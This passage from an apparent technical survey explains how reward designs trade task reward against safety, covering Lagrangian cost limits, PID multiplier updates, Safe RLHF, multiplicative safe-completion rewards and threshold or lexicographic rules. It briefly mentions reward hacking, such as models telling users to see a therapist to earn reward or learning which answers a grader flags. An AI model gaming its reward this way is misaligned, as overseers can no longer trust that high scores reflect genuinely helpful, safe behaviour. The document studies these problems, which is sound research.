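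The weight also depends on the lowest possible score, because SAW shifts each scale so that its minimum is about zero. Suppose half the answers contain an insult scored −1 and the rest score 0. If −1 is the worst possible score, the coefficient of variation is 1. If the scale runs down to −100 to allow for catastrophes, the coefficient is 0.005 for the same answers. He et al. acknowledge that the method is sensitive to large negative minimums.

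When the weights change during training, no single number describes the exchange rate over a whole run, and even the average can be misleading. On the instruction-following test, COVER satisfied 71.4 percent of the instructions, while training with its weights fixed at their averages satisfied 67.6 percent but gave higher helpfulness. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but they suggest that the timing of the changes matters.

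With SAW, designers can keep some influence over a moving rate by multiplying the weights by fixed priorities. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a ratio of 1.5 to 0.75 to 0.75 for accuracy, format and length. Average accuracy was 57.4 percent when the ratio only set the starting weights and 60.2 percent when it continued to influence them throughout training. The weights still moved in response to the rewards, so determining the exchange rate would require a record of them at each update.

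## Safety as a constraint and the multiplier as its price

The moving weights described so far respond to covariances, gradients or the spread of scores, none of which measures how much harm is acceptable. With a cost limit, the designer specifies that amount as the largest expected safety cost the trained policy may have, and an algorithm raises or lowers the penalty weight until the policy meets the limit.

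### A limit in place of a weight

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a reinforcement learning task by its states, its actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to

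maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) and C(π) are the expected return and cost, as before, and d is the cost limit.

Suppose the delivery robot can learn a medium policy (27 parcels a day, 1 collision) in addition to the fast policy (30 parcels, 2 collisions) and the careful one (20 parcels, none). If the limit is 1 collision a day, the medium policy is best. If the limit is an average of 0.5, the robot does best by using the medium policy on half the days and the careful one on the rest, which averages 23.5 parcels a day.

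### The multiplier as a shadow price

Lagrangian methods solve this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty. They use the function

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, can't be negative. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible when λ takes whatever value makes L smallest. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without end, so such a policy can't win. If a policy meets the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The winner is therefore the policy with the highest return within the limit.

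In practice, algorithms fix the penalty weight λ, improve the policy, and then adjust λ. While λ is fixed, the term λ · d is the same for every policy, so improving the policy is ordinary training on a weighted sum. Constrained training thus amounts to a search for the λ that produces the chosen amount of harm.

That weight has a meaning of its own. Let P(d) be the highest return possible under the limit d, and λ* the multiplier that goes with it. At λ*, no policy has a value of L above P(d). This includes the best policy under some other limit d′, which has a return of P(d′) and a cost of at most d′. It follows that

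P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ* · (d′ − d)

Loosening the limit by one unit gains at most λ*, and tightening it by one unit loses at least λ*. Where the curve of best returns has no corner, λ* is exactly its slope. Economists call this quantity the shadow price of the limit. For the robot, it is the number of extra parcels per extra collision allowed:

| Limit, collisions per day | Best average deliveries | Multiplier |
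|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 27 | anything from 3 to 7 |
| 1.5 | 28.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 |

The curve has a corner at a limit of 1. Allowing the first collision adds 7 parcels and allowing a second adds only 3, so any multiplier between 3 and 7 makes the medium policy best. At a limit of 3, even the fast policy stays below the limit, so raising it further adds no parcels.

Rescoring the parcels doesn't change the robot's behavior here, because the limit is in collisions and the algorithm finds the new multipliers by itself.

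### When the right multiplier exists

The argument so far assumes that the best choice of λ brings L down to the best return within the limit. Suppose the robot has only the fast and careful policies and must use the same one every day. Under a limit of 1 collision, it has to be careful and delivers 20 parcels. But whatever λ is, one of the two policies has an L of at least 25, and at λ = 5 both have exactly 25. The difference of 5 parcels is the duality gap. The gap disappears if the robot can alternate between the policies, because it then averages 25 parcels and 1 collision a day.

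*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Santiago Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap. The proof requires bounded rewards and costs, a free choice among all policies, including randomized ones, and Slater's condition, which holds when at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) gives the example of a language model that meets this condition by refusing to answer harmful questions.

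Such a fallback policy also limits the multiplier, which can't exceed the return lost by switching to the fallback, divided by the fallback's margin below the limit. With a limit of 1, the careful robot gives up 7 parcels and has a margin of 1 collision, so the multiplier is at most 7. A limit of zero collisions leaves no margin, since no policy can have fewer. Slater's condition then fails, and in some tasks no finite multiplier enforces the limit.

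A neural network can't represent every policy, so a small gap may remain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, prove that for a language model the gap is at most

(M + β + M · Λ) · ν

M is the largest size of any score, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Λ is the sum of the multipliers under slightly tighter limits, and ν measures how far the network may be from matching an arbitrary policy. If M is 10, β is 0.1, Λ is 2 and ν is 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.3 points of reward. Larger multipliers make the bound looser. The bound applies to the best the network could do, which training may not reach.

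### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Since nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, the algorithm updates it as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, and η sets the speed.

Stooke and colleagues explain why this rule tends to overshoot. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations, so it grows as long as the cost exceeds the limit, even if the cost is falling quickly. When the cost reaches the limit, the penalty is at its peak and pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then shrinks until the cost rises above the limit again. In one simulated task, the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

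Engineers call a controller that responds to a running total an integral controller. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · D)

Here e is the current violation, C − d. I is the running total of violations, which can't go below zero, and D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three constants K set the strength of each term. Suppose the limit is 25, K_P and K_I are both 0.1, and the cost falls from 35 to 25 over three updates:

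| Cost | Multiplier, integral term only | Multiplier with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proportional term raises the penalty immediately and removes the increase as the violation shrinks. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it can be unstable. In their analysis, the policy and the multiplier behave like a weight on a spring, and the proportional term adds friction without changing where the weight comes to rest.

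The multiplier doesn't equal the shadow price while it is still oscillating, so a value read in the middle of training may be far too high or too low. If the program also balances the lengths of the reward and cost gradients, as Stooke and colleagues' program does, even the final value isn't in units of reward per unit of cost.

### Choosing a limit instead of a weight

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard framework for safe exploration. They worked at OpenAI, and Packt Hub quotes the company's argument for limits: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". A designer may be able to say how many collisions are too many without knowing how many parcels a collision is worth. According to Spoor and colleagues, Ray and colleagues also hold that safety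 requirements saturate, meaning that once a system meets the threshold, reducing cost further doesn't make it any safer.

Saturation is plausible for a limit on the torque in a robot's joint, where torque below the rated value does no damage. It is much less plausible for collisions, since a robot that has one collision a week is safer than one that has one a day, whatever the limit is.

Another objection is that the limit is as arbitrary as the weight it replaces. Spoor and colleagues observe that people often pick a limit without considering how much it restricts the task. Setting the robot's limit at 0.5 implies an exchange rate of 7 parcels per collision, and setting it at 1.5 implies a rate of 3, but the person choosing the limit may not know either number. Anyone who can justify a limit by weighing parcels against collisions could have used the weight directly.

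A limit is at least stated in units of harm. A city council can compare a limit of one collision a day with the record of human couriers without knowing how the programmers score a parcel. This advantage is smaller when the cost is a learned score, because few people know what a cost of −3 means.

Limits and weights also behave differently when the technology changes. In this example, the limit is 1 collision a day and the weight is 5 parcels per collision:

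| Robot | Deliveries: careful, medium, fast | Best policy under the limit | Best policy with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 27, 30 | medium | medium |
| Faster motor | 20, 33, 40 | medium | fast |
| Better brakes | 26, 29, 30 | medium | careful |

A faster motor increases the reward for recklessness. Under the fixed weight, collisions double, while the limit holds them at 1 a day and the multiplier rises to between 7 and 13 parcels. Better brakes reduce the reward lost by being careful. The fixed weight then eliminates collisions, but the limit still permits one a day in exchange for 3 extra parcels. A limit therefore protects people when a system's capabilities grow, but someone has to tighten it when safety requires giving up less reward.

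### Prices in eight robot tasks

Spoor and colleagues measured how return and cost trade off in eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In four of them, a simple robot moves around a plane and must avoid hazards. In the other four, robots with legs or other joints run as fast as they can without exceeding a speed limit. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They also compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary update and a PID update, at two cost limits per task. They ran each configuration ten times, for a total of 2,480 runs.

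The best multiplier depended on both the task and the cost limit, as did the slope of the Pareto front, which is the shadow price. In a task where the robot circles within a boundary, tightening the limit reduced return a lot below a cost of about 20 and little above it. In a button-pressing task, the slope was roughly constant. For a one-legged hopping robot, the front was steep at low costs, flatter between about 25 and 300, and then steep again.

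The hopping robot's curve can't be the true front, because alternating between a policy from each steep part would give better results than the policies in the flatter stretch, just as the delivery robot can average its fast and careful days. The curve's shape more likely comes from imperfect training or smoothing across runs, and Spoor and colleagues attribute some irregularities to smoothing. The measured slopes are therefore estimates of what this training method achieved, and the slopes under perfect training might differ.

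PointGoal, in which the robot has to reach a target while avoiding hazards, shows how hard the updates are to compare. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost:

| Multiplier | Limit of 10 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 5.80 / 8.49 | 23.80 / 25.48 |
| Ordinary update | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.83 / 25.52 |
| PID update | 22.34 / 27.47 | 24.73 / 30.84 |

With a cost limit of 10, the PID update earned more than three times the return of the others, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. Of the two methods that met the limit, the ordinary update did slightly better. No method met the limit of 25 on average. Raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the ordinary update's return by 16.2 and its cost by 16.5, or about 1 point of return per unit of cost. In the circling task, the same change doubled the cost and brought no extra return on average.

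No method won all 16 comparisons, where the winner is the method with the highest average return among those that met the limit. The ordinary update won 7, the PID update won 6, the fixed multiplier won 2, and one comparison had no winner. The PID update exceeded the limit in 7 comparisons and the ordinary update in 4.

Spoor and colleagues tested PID control at only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and no derivative term. In PointGoal, a violation of 17 units added only 0.0017 to the integral term at each update. If the program updated the multiplier once per 20,000 steps of experience, the integral term would have grown by only about 3 over the whole run, so the multiplier may have risen too slowly.

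Results also varied widely between runs, and a method that met the limit on average could still produce individual policies that broke it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. They recommend testing every method at several limits, both where the front is steep and where it is flat.

### A smoother multiplier

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the instability to the structure of the problem. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimizes L jumps from zero when the cost is below the limit to the largest permitted value when the cost is above it. Small update steps soften this jump, but the multiplier can still oscillate as the policy changes.

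The SDLA method calculates the multiplier from a modified function whose minimum moves smoothly as the costs change. The modification gives extra weight to the costs of high-scoring episodes and adds a term that discourages large multipliers, so the penalty can start before the average cost reaches the limit. If every episode has the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost reaches half the limit.

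On two running tasks, Yu and colleagues measured how often the cost exceeded the limit during training. With the ordinary update, it did so 38.7 percent of the time for a four-legged robot and 41.7 percent for a two-legged one. SDLA reduced these figures to 6.7 and 13.0 percent, with about the same return or a little more. Starting early explains only part of the reduction, because a variant that also started at half the limit but didn't adapt to the current average cost still exceeded the limit 24.8 percent of the time with the four-legged robot.

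On the Doom tasks, where a fixed weight had uneven effects, SDLA was the only one of seven methods whose average cost met the limit in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty. In the easiest version of weapon delivery, it earned a reward of 19.46 with a cost of 12.80, while the PID update earned 8.99 with a cost of 49.79, just under the limit of 50. The PID policy was therefore far from the Pareto front. Its multiplier kept the cost under the limit, but it can't have been a good estimate of how much reward must be given up for safety in that task.

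SDLA's multiplier doesn't generally equal the shadow price either, because the smoothing shifts it. The proof that SDLA finds the constrained optimum applies only to one setting of the smoothing, and that setting depends on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought cost limits to the training of language models on human feedback. Crowdworkers first labeled each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Asking about the two separately raised agreement among the workers to 69.0 percent on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

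The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. A limit needs a fixed zero point, which rankings alone don't provide, so Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to train the cost model so that

P(answer labeled unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−cost)

An answer with a cost of 0 is equally likely to be labeled safe or unsafe. The chance of an unsafe label is 4.7 percent at a cost of −3 and 95.3 percent at a cost of 3.

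Training maximized the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. The update multiplied λ instead of adding to it, so that it always stayed positive:

λ ← λ · exp(α · λ · (C − d))

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, collecting new human data for each. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the other two. By the end, the share of answers that human reviewers considered harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and reviewers also rated the answers more helpful. The multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement, because the new data also changed the training and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had designed to provoke harmful answers.

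A comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier better. In the first round, Dai and colleagues also trained models with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the original model's. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier should do just as well. The experiment doesn't show whether the right value lay between the weights they tried or whether a weight that changes over time makes training work better.

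The limit's reliability also depends on the cost model's accuracy. The model scored answers on the correct side of zero 95.6 percent of the time in the first round but only about 85 percent in the later rounds, when the prompts were harder.

### Later methods for language models

Safe RLHF updates the model and the multiplier together, and Zhang and colleagues report that such methods often fail to converge. Their method trains the model for a while at one multiplier, measures the safety of its answers to 600 prompts, and only then changes the multiplier. They required the average safety score to improve over the starting model by a set amount, from 3 to 9 points. The method came closer to these targets than an earlier one that calculates the multiplier once in advance. The earlier method tended to fall short of small targets and overshoot large ones.

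Another of their experiments shows the price rising as limits tighten. They trained a model to be helpful while requiring minimum improvements in both harmlessness and humor:

| Required improvement in each | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.11 |
| 0.3 | +0.99 |
| 0.4 | +0.91 |
| 0.5 | +0.78 |
| 1.0 | −0.02 |

Raising both requirements by one unit would lower helpfulness by about 1.1 points between 0.2 and 0.5, and by about 1.6 points between 0.5 and 1.0. With this table, a designer can choose a limit knowing roughly how much it reduces helpfulness, which a single training run doesn't show.

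Du and colleagues designed PD-DPO to use less memory than Safe RLHF, which trains separate models for reward, cost and generating answers. PD-DPO trains only two models. It trains the first on helpfulness comparisons alone, then uses that model in place of a reward model while training the second on safety comparisons.

Du and colleagues prove that PD-DPO approaches the constrained optimum given enough data and updates, but the proof covers a version that adjusts the multiplier using repeated human safety labels. Because these labels are expensive to collect, the main experiments fix the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes the method a weighted sum again. Another version starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and adjusts the multiplier with a ready-made cost model, which clearly improved the results with less than an hour of extra training. The final Safe RLHF model still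 did better than every version of PD-DPO on the Safe RLHF team's test prompts, but PD-DPO did better on a test of truthfulness. Du and colleagues scored all the answers with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, which may have favored the Safe RLHF model.

### From average limits to limits in every state

Dai et al. and Du et al. both initially wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. They limited the average cost instead because the stricter requirement is hard to train for. A limit on the average allows many harmless cases to offset a severe one. If a scrape costs 1 and a serious injury costs 100, a robot limited to an average cost of 1 per day may seriously injure someone every hundred days if it does no other harm.

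Costs below zero make the problem worse. Suppose nine answers have a cost of −5 and a tenth has a cost of 15. The average is −3, which meets the stricter Safe RLHF limit, although the tenth answer is almost certainly harmful. A model can also offset such an answer by lowering the costs of answers that were already harmless.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a condition on each state. Let F(x) be the discounted number of future violations if the system starts in state x and follows its policy. The condition is F(x) ≤ 0, meaning that no violation ever follows. Each state needs its own multiplier, and a neural network supplies them because a robot can be in infinitely many states. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single multiplier, which would apply the same penalty everywhere,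 makes a system too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones.

Earlier multiplier networks were unstable. When the network raises the penalty in one dangerous state, it also raises it in similar states that may be safe, and as the policy moves on to new situations, the network can forget the dangers of old ones. Zhang and colleagues made two changes. They added a penalty on the square of the violation, which responds immediately while the multiplier is still catching up. They also calculate a target for each state,

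max(0, λ(x) + ρ · F(x))

where ρ is the strength of the squared penalty, and train the network to match these targets. On eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the method had the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods they compared, with much smaller swings during training.

The exchange rate now depends on the situation. In a navigation task, the multiplier was high inside obstacles, and the zone of high values around them grew as the robot moved faster and needed more distance to brake. A sensible driver also leaves more room at higher speeds. But no single number can describe how much return the system gives up for safety, and anyone checking it would need the whole network.

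The guarantees are weaker than the condition suggests. The convergence proof assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy and the violations are a convex one, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to establish in this setting. They also relaxed the condition to F(x) ≤ 0.1 in the experiments to keep the robots from becoming too cautious, which would permit a 10 percent chance of one immediate violation. F also counts every violation equally, whether it is a light touch or a crash at full speed.

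## Products, thresholds and strict priority instead of a sum

When every state has its own multiplier, the exchange rate depends on the situation. Multiplying task reward by a safety score has a similar effect, with no multiplier to train. Other rules switch from one score to the other at a threshold, or count task reward only when two options are equally safe. Most of these rules replace the safety cost with a safety score that is high when an answer is safe.

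### Helpfulness times safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method as a replacement for teaching a model either to comply or to refuse. In one example, a user asks for the electrical details of igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to refuse harmful requests, answered in full when the wording sounded technical and refused when nearly the same request sounded suspicious. Such requests are called dual-use because the answer could serve a fireworks display or an attack.

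In safe-completion training, the model first learns from example answers of three kinds: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has s = 1, a severe or definitive violation has s = 0, and borderline, minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter post about the same work, presents the method as the next step after the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, which added fitted safety terms to a helpfulness score.

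To find the exchange rate, suppose safety falls by Δ and helpfulness rises just enough to keep the reward the same. The new helpfulness must be hs / (s − Δ), so the increase is

h · Δ / (s − Δ)

For small changes, this comes to h/s units of helpfulness per unit of safety.

| Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Extra helpfulness that offsets losing 0.1 of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
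| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.90, which is impossible |

The last row is impossible because helpfulness can't exceed 1. A 10 percent loss of safety always takes an 11 percent gain in helpfulness to offset, so the rate hardly varies in percentage terms. In absolute terms, the gain needed to offset a given loss of safety is smallest when an answer is safe but not very helpful, which is often the case with a dangerous request. If the best safe reply has a helpfulness of 0.3, it earns 0.3. A more revealing reply with a helpfulness of 0.7 earns 0.35 if the grader rates its safety at 0.5, and 0.28 if the rating is 0.4.

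### The grading scale decides

Multiplying every helpfulness score by ten multiplies every reward by ten, so the ranking of answers stays the same. Multiplying the safety score by a penalty weight doesn't change the ranking either. To make safety count for more, a designer has to change the shape of the scale, for example by squaring the safety score, which doubles the exchange rate to 2h/s.

Moving the zero point does change the ranking. For evaluation, Yuan and colleagues graded helpfulness from 1 (no value) to 4 (a full answer), with 2 for general safety advice. If these grades were multiplied directly by safety, a full answer with a safety of 0.5 would tie with fully safe advice graded 2, since both would earn 2. If the grades were first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the full answer would earn 0.5 and the advice 0.33. The Nash bargaining solution in economics also multiplies scores, but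 its zero has a meaning because each party's score is its gain over what it would get without a deal.

The choice of zero on the safety scale matters even more. A clear but limited violation and instructions for a biological weapon can both have s = 0, and then both get a reward of 0. A safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0 also gets a reward of 0, so the reward doesn't favor it over the weapon instructions. Credit for indirect helpfulness reduces this problem, because a considerate refusal can then get a good score.

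That credit also affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a model can choose a safe reply with a reward of h, or a full answer that the grader might score as safe, for a reward of 1, or as a severe violation, for a reward of 0. The full answer has the higher average reward whenever the chance of a violation is below 1 − h. That threshold is 20 percent if the safe reply earns 0.8, and 70 percent if it earns 0.3. This is the same calculation as the indifference point for driving rewards. With a weighted sum, a larger penalty could reduce the risk worth taking, but this product can't go below zero, so a violation can only take away the reward the model would otherwise have earned. In practice, a model may learn which answers the grader scores as violations and avoid the gamble.

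A finer safety scale would help. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model to distinguish borderline from severe violations, using safety rules that developers can change in plain language. When the safety score is multiplied by the task reward, though, the extra detail only matters for safety scores above zero.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, let the multiplier become negative. Their method for robots and other agents multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the total expected cost C of the episode and a cost limit d:

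weight = b^d / (b^d − 1) · (1 − b^(C − d))

With b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is about 0.996 at a cost of 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. Each extra unit of cost therefore takes away almost no reward until the cost nears the limit, and then the loss grows steeply. But the rule only works for positive task rewards. At a cost of 26, a task reward of −1 becomes +2, so an agent already over the limit would gain by doing badly at its task. A designer can avoid this by shifting the rewards to make them all positive, but the size of the shift then affects the exchange rate.

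### Safe-completion in practice

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment, training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded four answers to each.

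In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Among the released models, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Helpfulness, measured only on safe answers, rose in both comparisons. The largest helpfulness gain in the controlled experiment was on malicious prompts, at more than 1 point on the 1-to-4 scale. Part of that gain comes from the grading, because a bare refusal gets a 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives can get a 3.

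Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers in the controlled experiment and to half as many in the comparison of released models. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grading model rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models in the controlled experiment were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

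These results are good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the effect of multiplying the two scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers and was rewarded for indirect help. Yuan and colleagues compared it with refusal training, not with training on a weighted sum of the same scores.

Other researchers have since used the product to evaluate finished models. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. They reduced each safety score to 0 or 1 and multiplied it by the helpfulness score. GPT-5.4 did best of the 20 models, with an average of 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these figures by design, because they often leave little room for safe help.

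An average of products can hide a very lenient exchange rate. A model that is always safe but has a helpfulness of 0.5 gets the same score as one that answers half its prompts perfectly and the other half dangerously. Uppaal and colleagues therefore also report how often a model is safe on all three versions of a task. Models with similar average safety differed considerably on this measure.

They also found that high-level answers to dual-use prompts were often unsafe, because an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often. OpenAI's policy permits high-level summaries in many borderline cases, and if a grader gives these summaries full marks for safety, the product does not penalize whatever danger they contain.

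### Adding logarithms

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a related rule from probability. They call an answer good on a property, such as harmlessness, if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. They use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the probability p that the answer is good from the difference between the two answers' scores. The reward for each property is log p, and the total reward is the sum of these. If raters judge the properties of a given answer independently, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

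Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 45 percent chance on the first and a 99 percent chance on the second. Each answer's raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to about 4.4, so a plain sum ranks the two equally. Multiplying the probabilities gives an 81 percent chance that the first answer is good on both properties and a 45 percent chance for the second, so the new rule favors the more balanced first answer.

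The exchange rate follows from the slope of log p as the score rises, which is 1 − p. One unit of harmlessness score is worth

(1 − p_harmless) / (1 − p_helpful)

units of helpfulness score, for small changes. When both probabilities are 90 percent, the rate is 1. If the answer is 99 percent likely to be helpful enough and 45 percent likely to be harmless enough, the rate is 55, and with the figures reversed it is about 0.02. The rule therefore puts most of its weight on whichever property is worse.

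Wang and colleagues adjust the reference answers instead of using weights, which they consider hard to interpret in this sum. For harmlessness on its own, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of answers sampled from the starting model. When they combined the two, they used the median for both in one experiment. In another, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because a weighted sum had worked best in that experiment with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness. These choices strongly affect the rate. If both probabilities are 90 percent, lowering the helpfulness reference by one unit raises the rate from 1 to about 2.5. Because the reference belongs to the same prompt, it also cancels the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry scores can carry from prompt to prompt.

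In tests with a small PaLM 2 model, the new rule beat the best of nine weighted sums. The test counted an answer as a success only if it was above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is close to what the rule optimizes. The comparison shows that the rule does what it was designed for, but not whether users would want that balance. The rule also reduced some tricks for earning reward, such as telling users to see a therapist or lawyer. These gains required both parts of the method, because subtracting the reference alone made no difference and taking the logarithm alone made results worse.

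The safe-completion reward resembles this rule, because a product ranks single answers exactly as the sum of their logarithms does. The two differ when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a safe reply earns 0.5, while a bolder one earns 1 if it turns out well and 0.001 if it doesn't. The bold reply is worthwhile up to a 50 percent chance of failure if we maximize the average product, but only up to 10 percent if we maximize the average logarithm. If failure earned 0, its logarithm would be minus infinity, so any chance of failure would rule out the bold reply under the average logarithm.

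### Switching at a threshold

Meta's chat models from 2023 used one score at a time. According to *Llama 2* (2023), developers tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. The reward was the safety score if the prompt had a tag or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The program then converted this number with a logit function and normalized it. Some invented scores show how the rule works:

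| Prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Tagged | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Untagged | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Untagged | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Untagged | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Helpfulness doesn't count on tagged prompts, so a slightly safer refusal beats a much more helpful answer. On untagged prompts, safety above the threshold adds nothing, but a drop in the safety score from 0.16 to 0.14 removes most of the reward. In the last two rows, an answer that fails the safety check outscores a safe but very unhelpful one, which is a flaw in the rule. Adding 0.15 to every helpfulness score would fix this, because failing answers would then always score lower than passing ones.

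On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers flagged at the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but the threshold missed 45 percent of the unsafe answers (a recall of 0.55). On an untagged prompt, the reward for those missed answers would have depended only on helpfulness. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers but also flag more harmless ones. The newsletter Interconnects criticized the rule for poorly handling cases where one score is high and the other low, which are the cases where an exchange rate matters.

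Later researchers still chose the score by type of prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) rewards responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless and ambiguous prompts for completing the task. It multiplies either reward by a score for correct format. This split gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than a single preference score for all prompts. However, responses to ambiguous prompts get no separate safety score, although dual-use requests are among the most ambiguous and are where OpenAI found refusal training weakest.

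Another option is to give fixed points for each level of safety. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives −1 for an unsafe answer, 1.25 for a safe one and 2.5 for one that is both safe and friendly, to encourage refusals that offer alternatives. Any safe answer scores higher than any unsafe one, but the points still imply an exchange rate when an answer might turn out to be unsafe. Trying for 2.5 at the risk of −1 has a higher expected score than a certain 1.25 as long as the chance of an unsafe answer is below about 36 percent.

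### Safety first, task reward second

Lexicographic priority compares policies by safety first and by task reward only when they are equally safe, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The delivery robot would choose its careful policy, which delivers 20 parcels with no collisions, over any policy with even a slight chance of a collision. It would also choose the careful policy over staying parked, which is equally safe but delivers no parcels.

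Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two kinds of algorithm for strict priority. One kind estimates how much safety and task reward each action will lead to, keeps the actions whose safety is within a small tolerance τ of the best, and picks the one with the most task reward. The other kind trains the policy for safety and, more slowly, for task reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to stop safety from falling more than τ below the level already reached. The tolerance shrinks during training.

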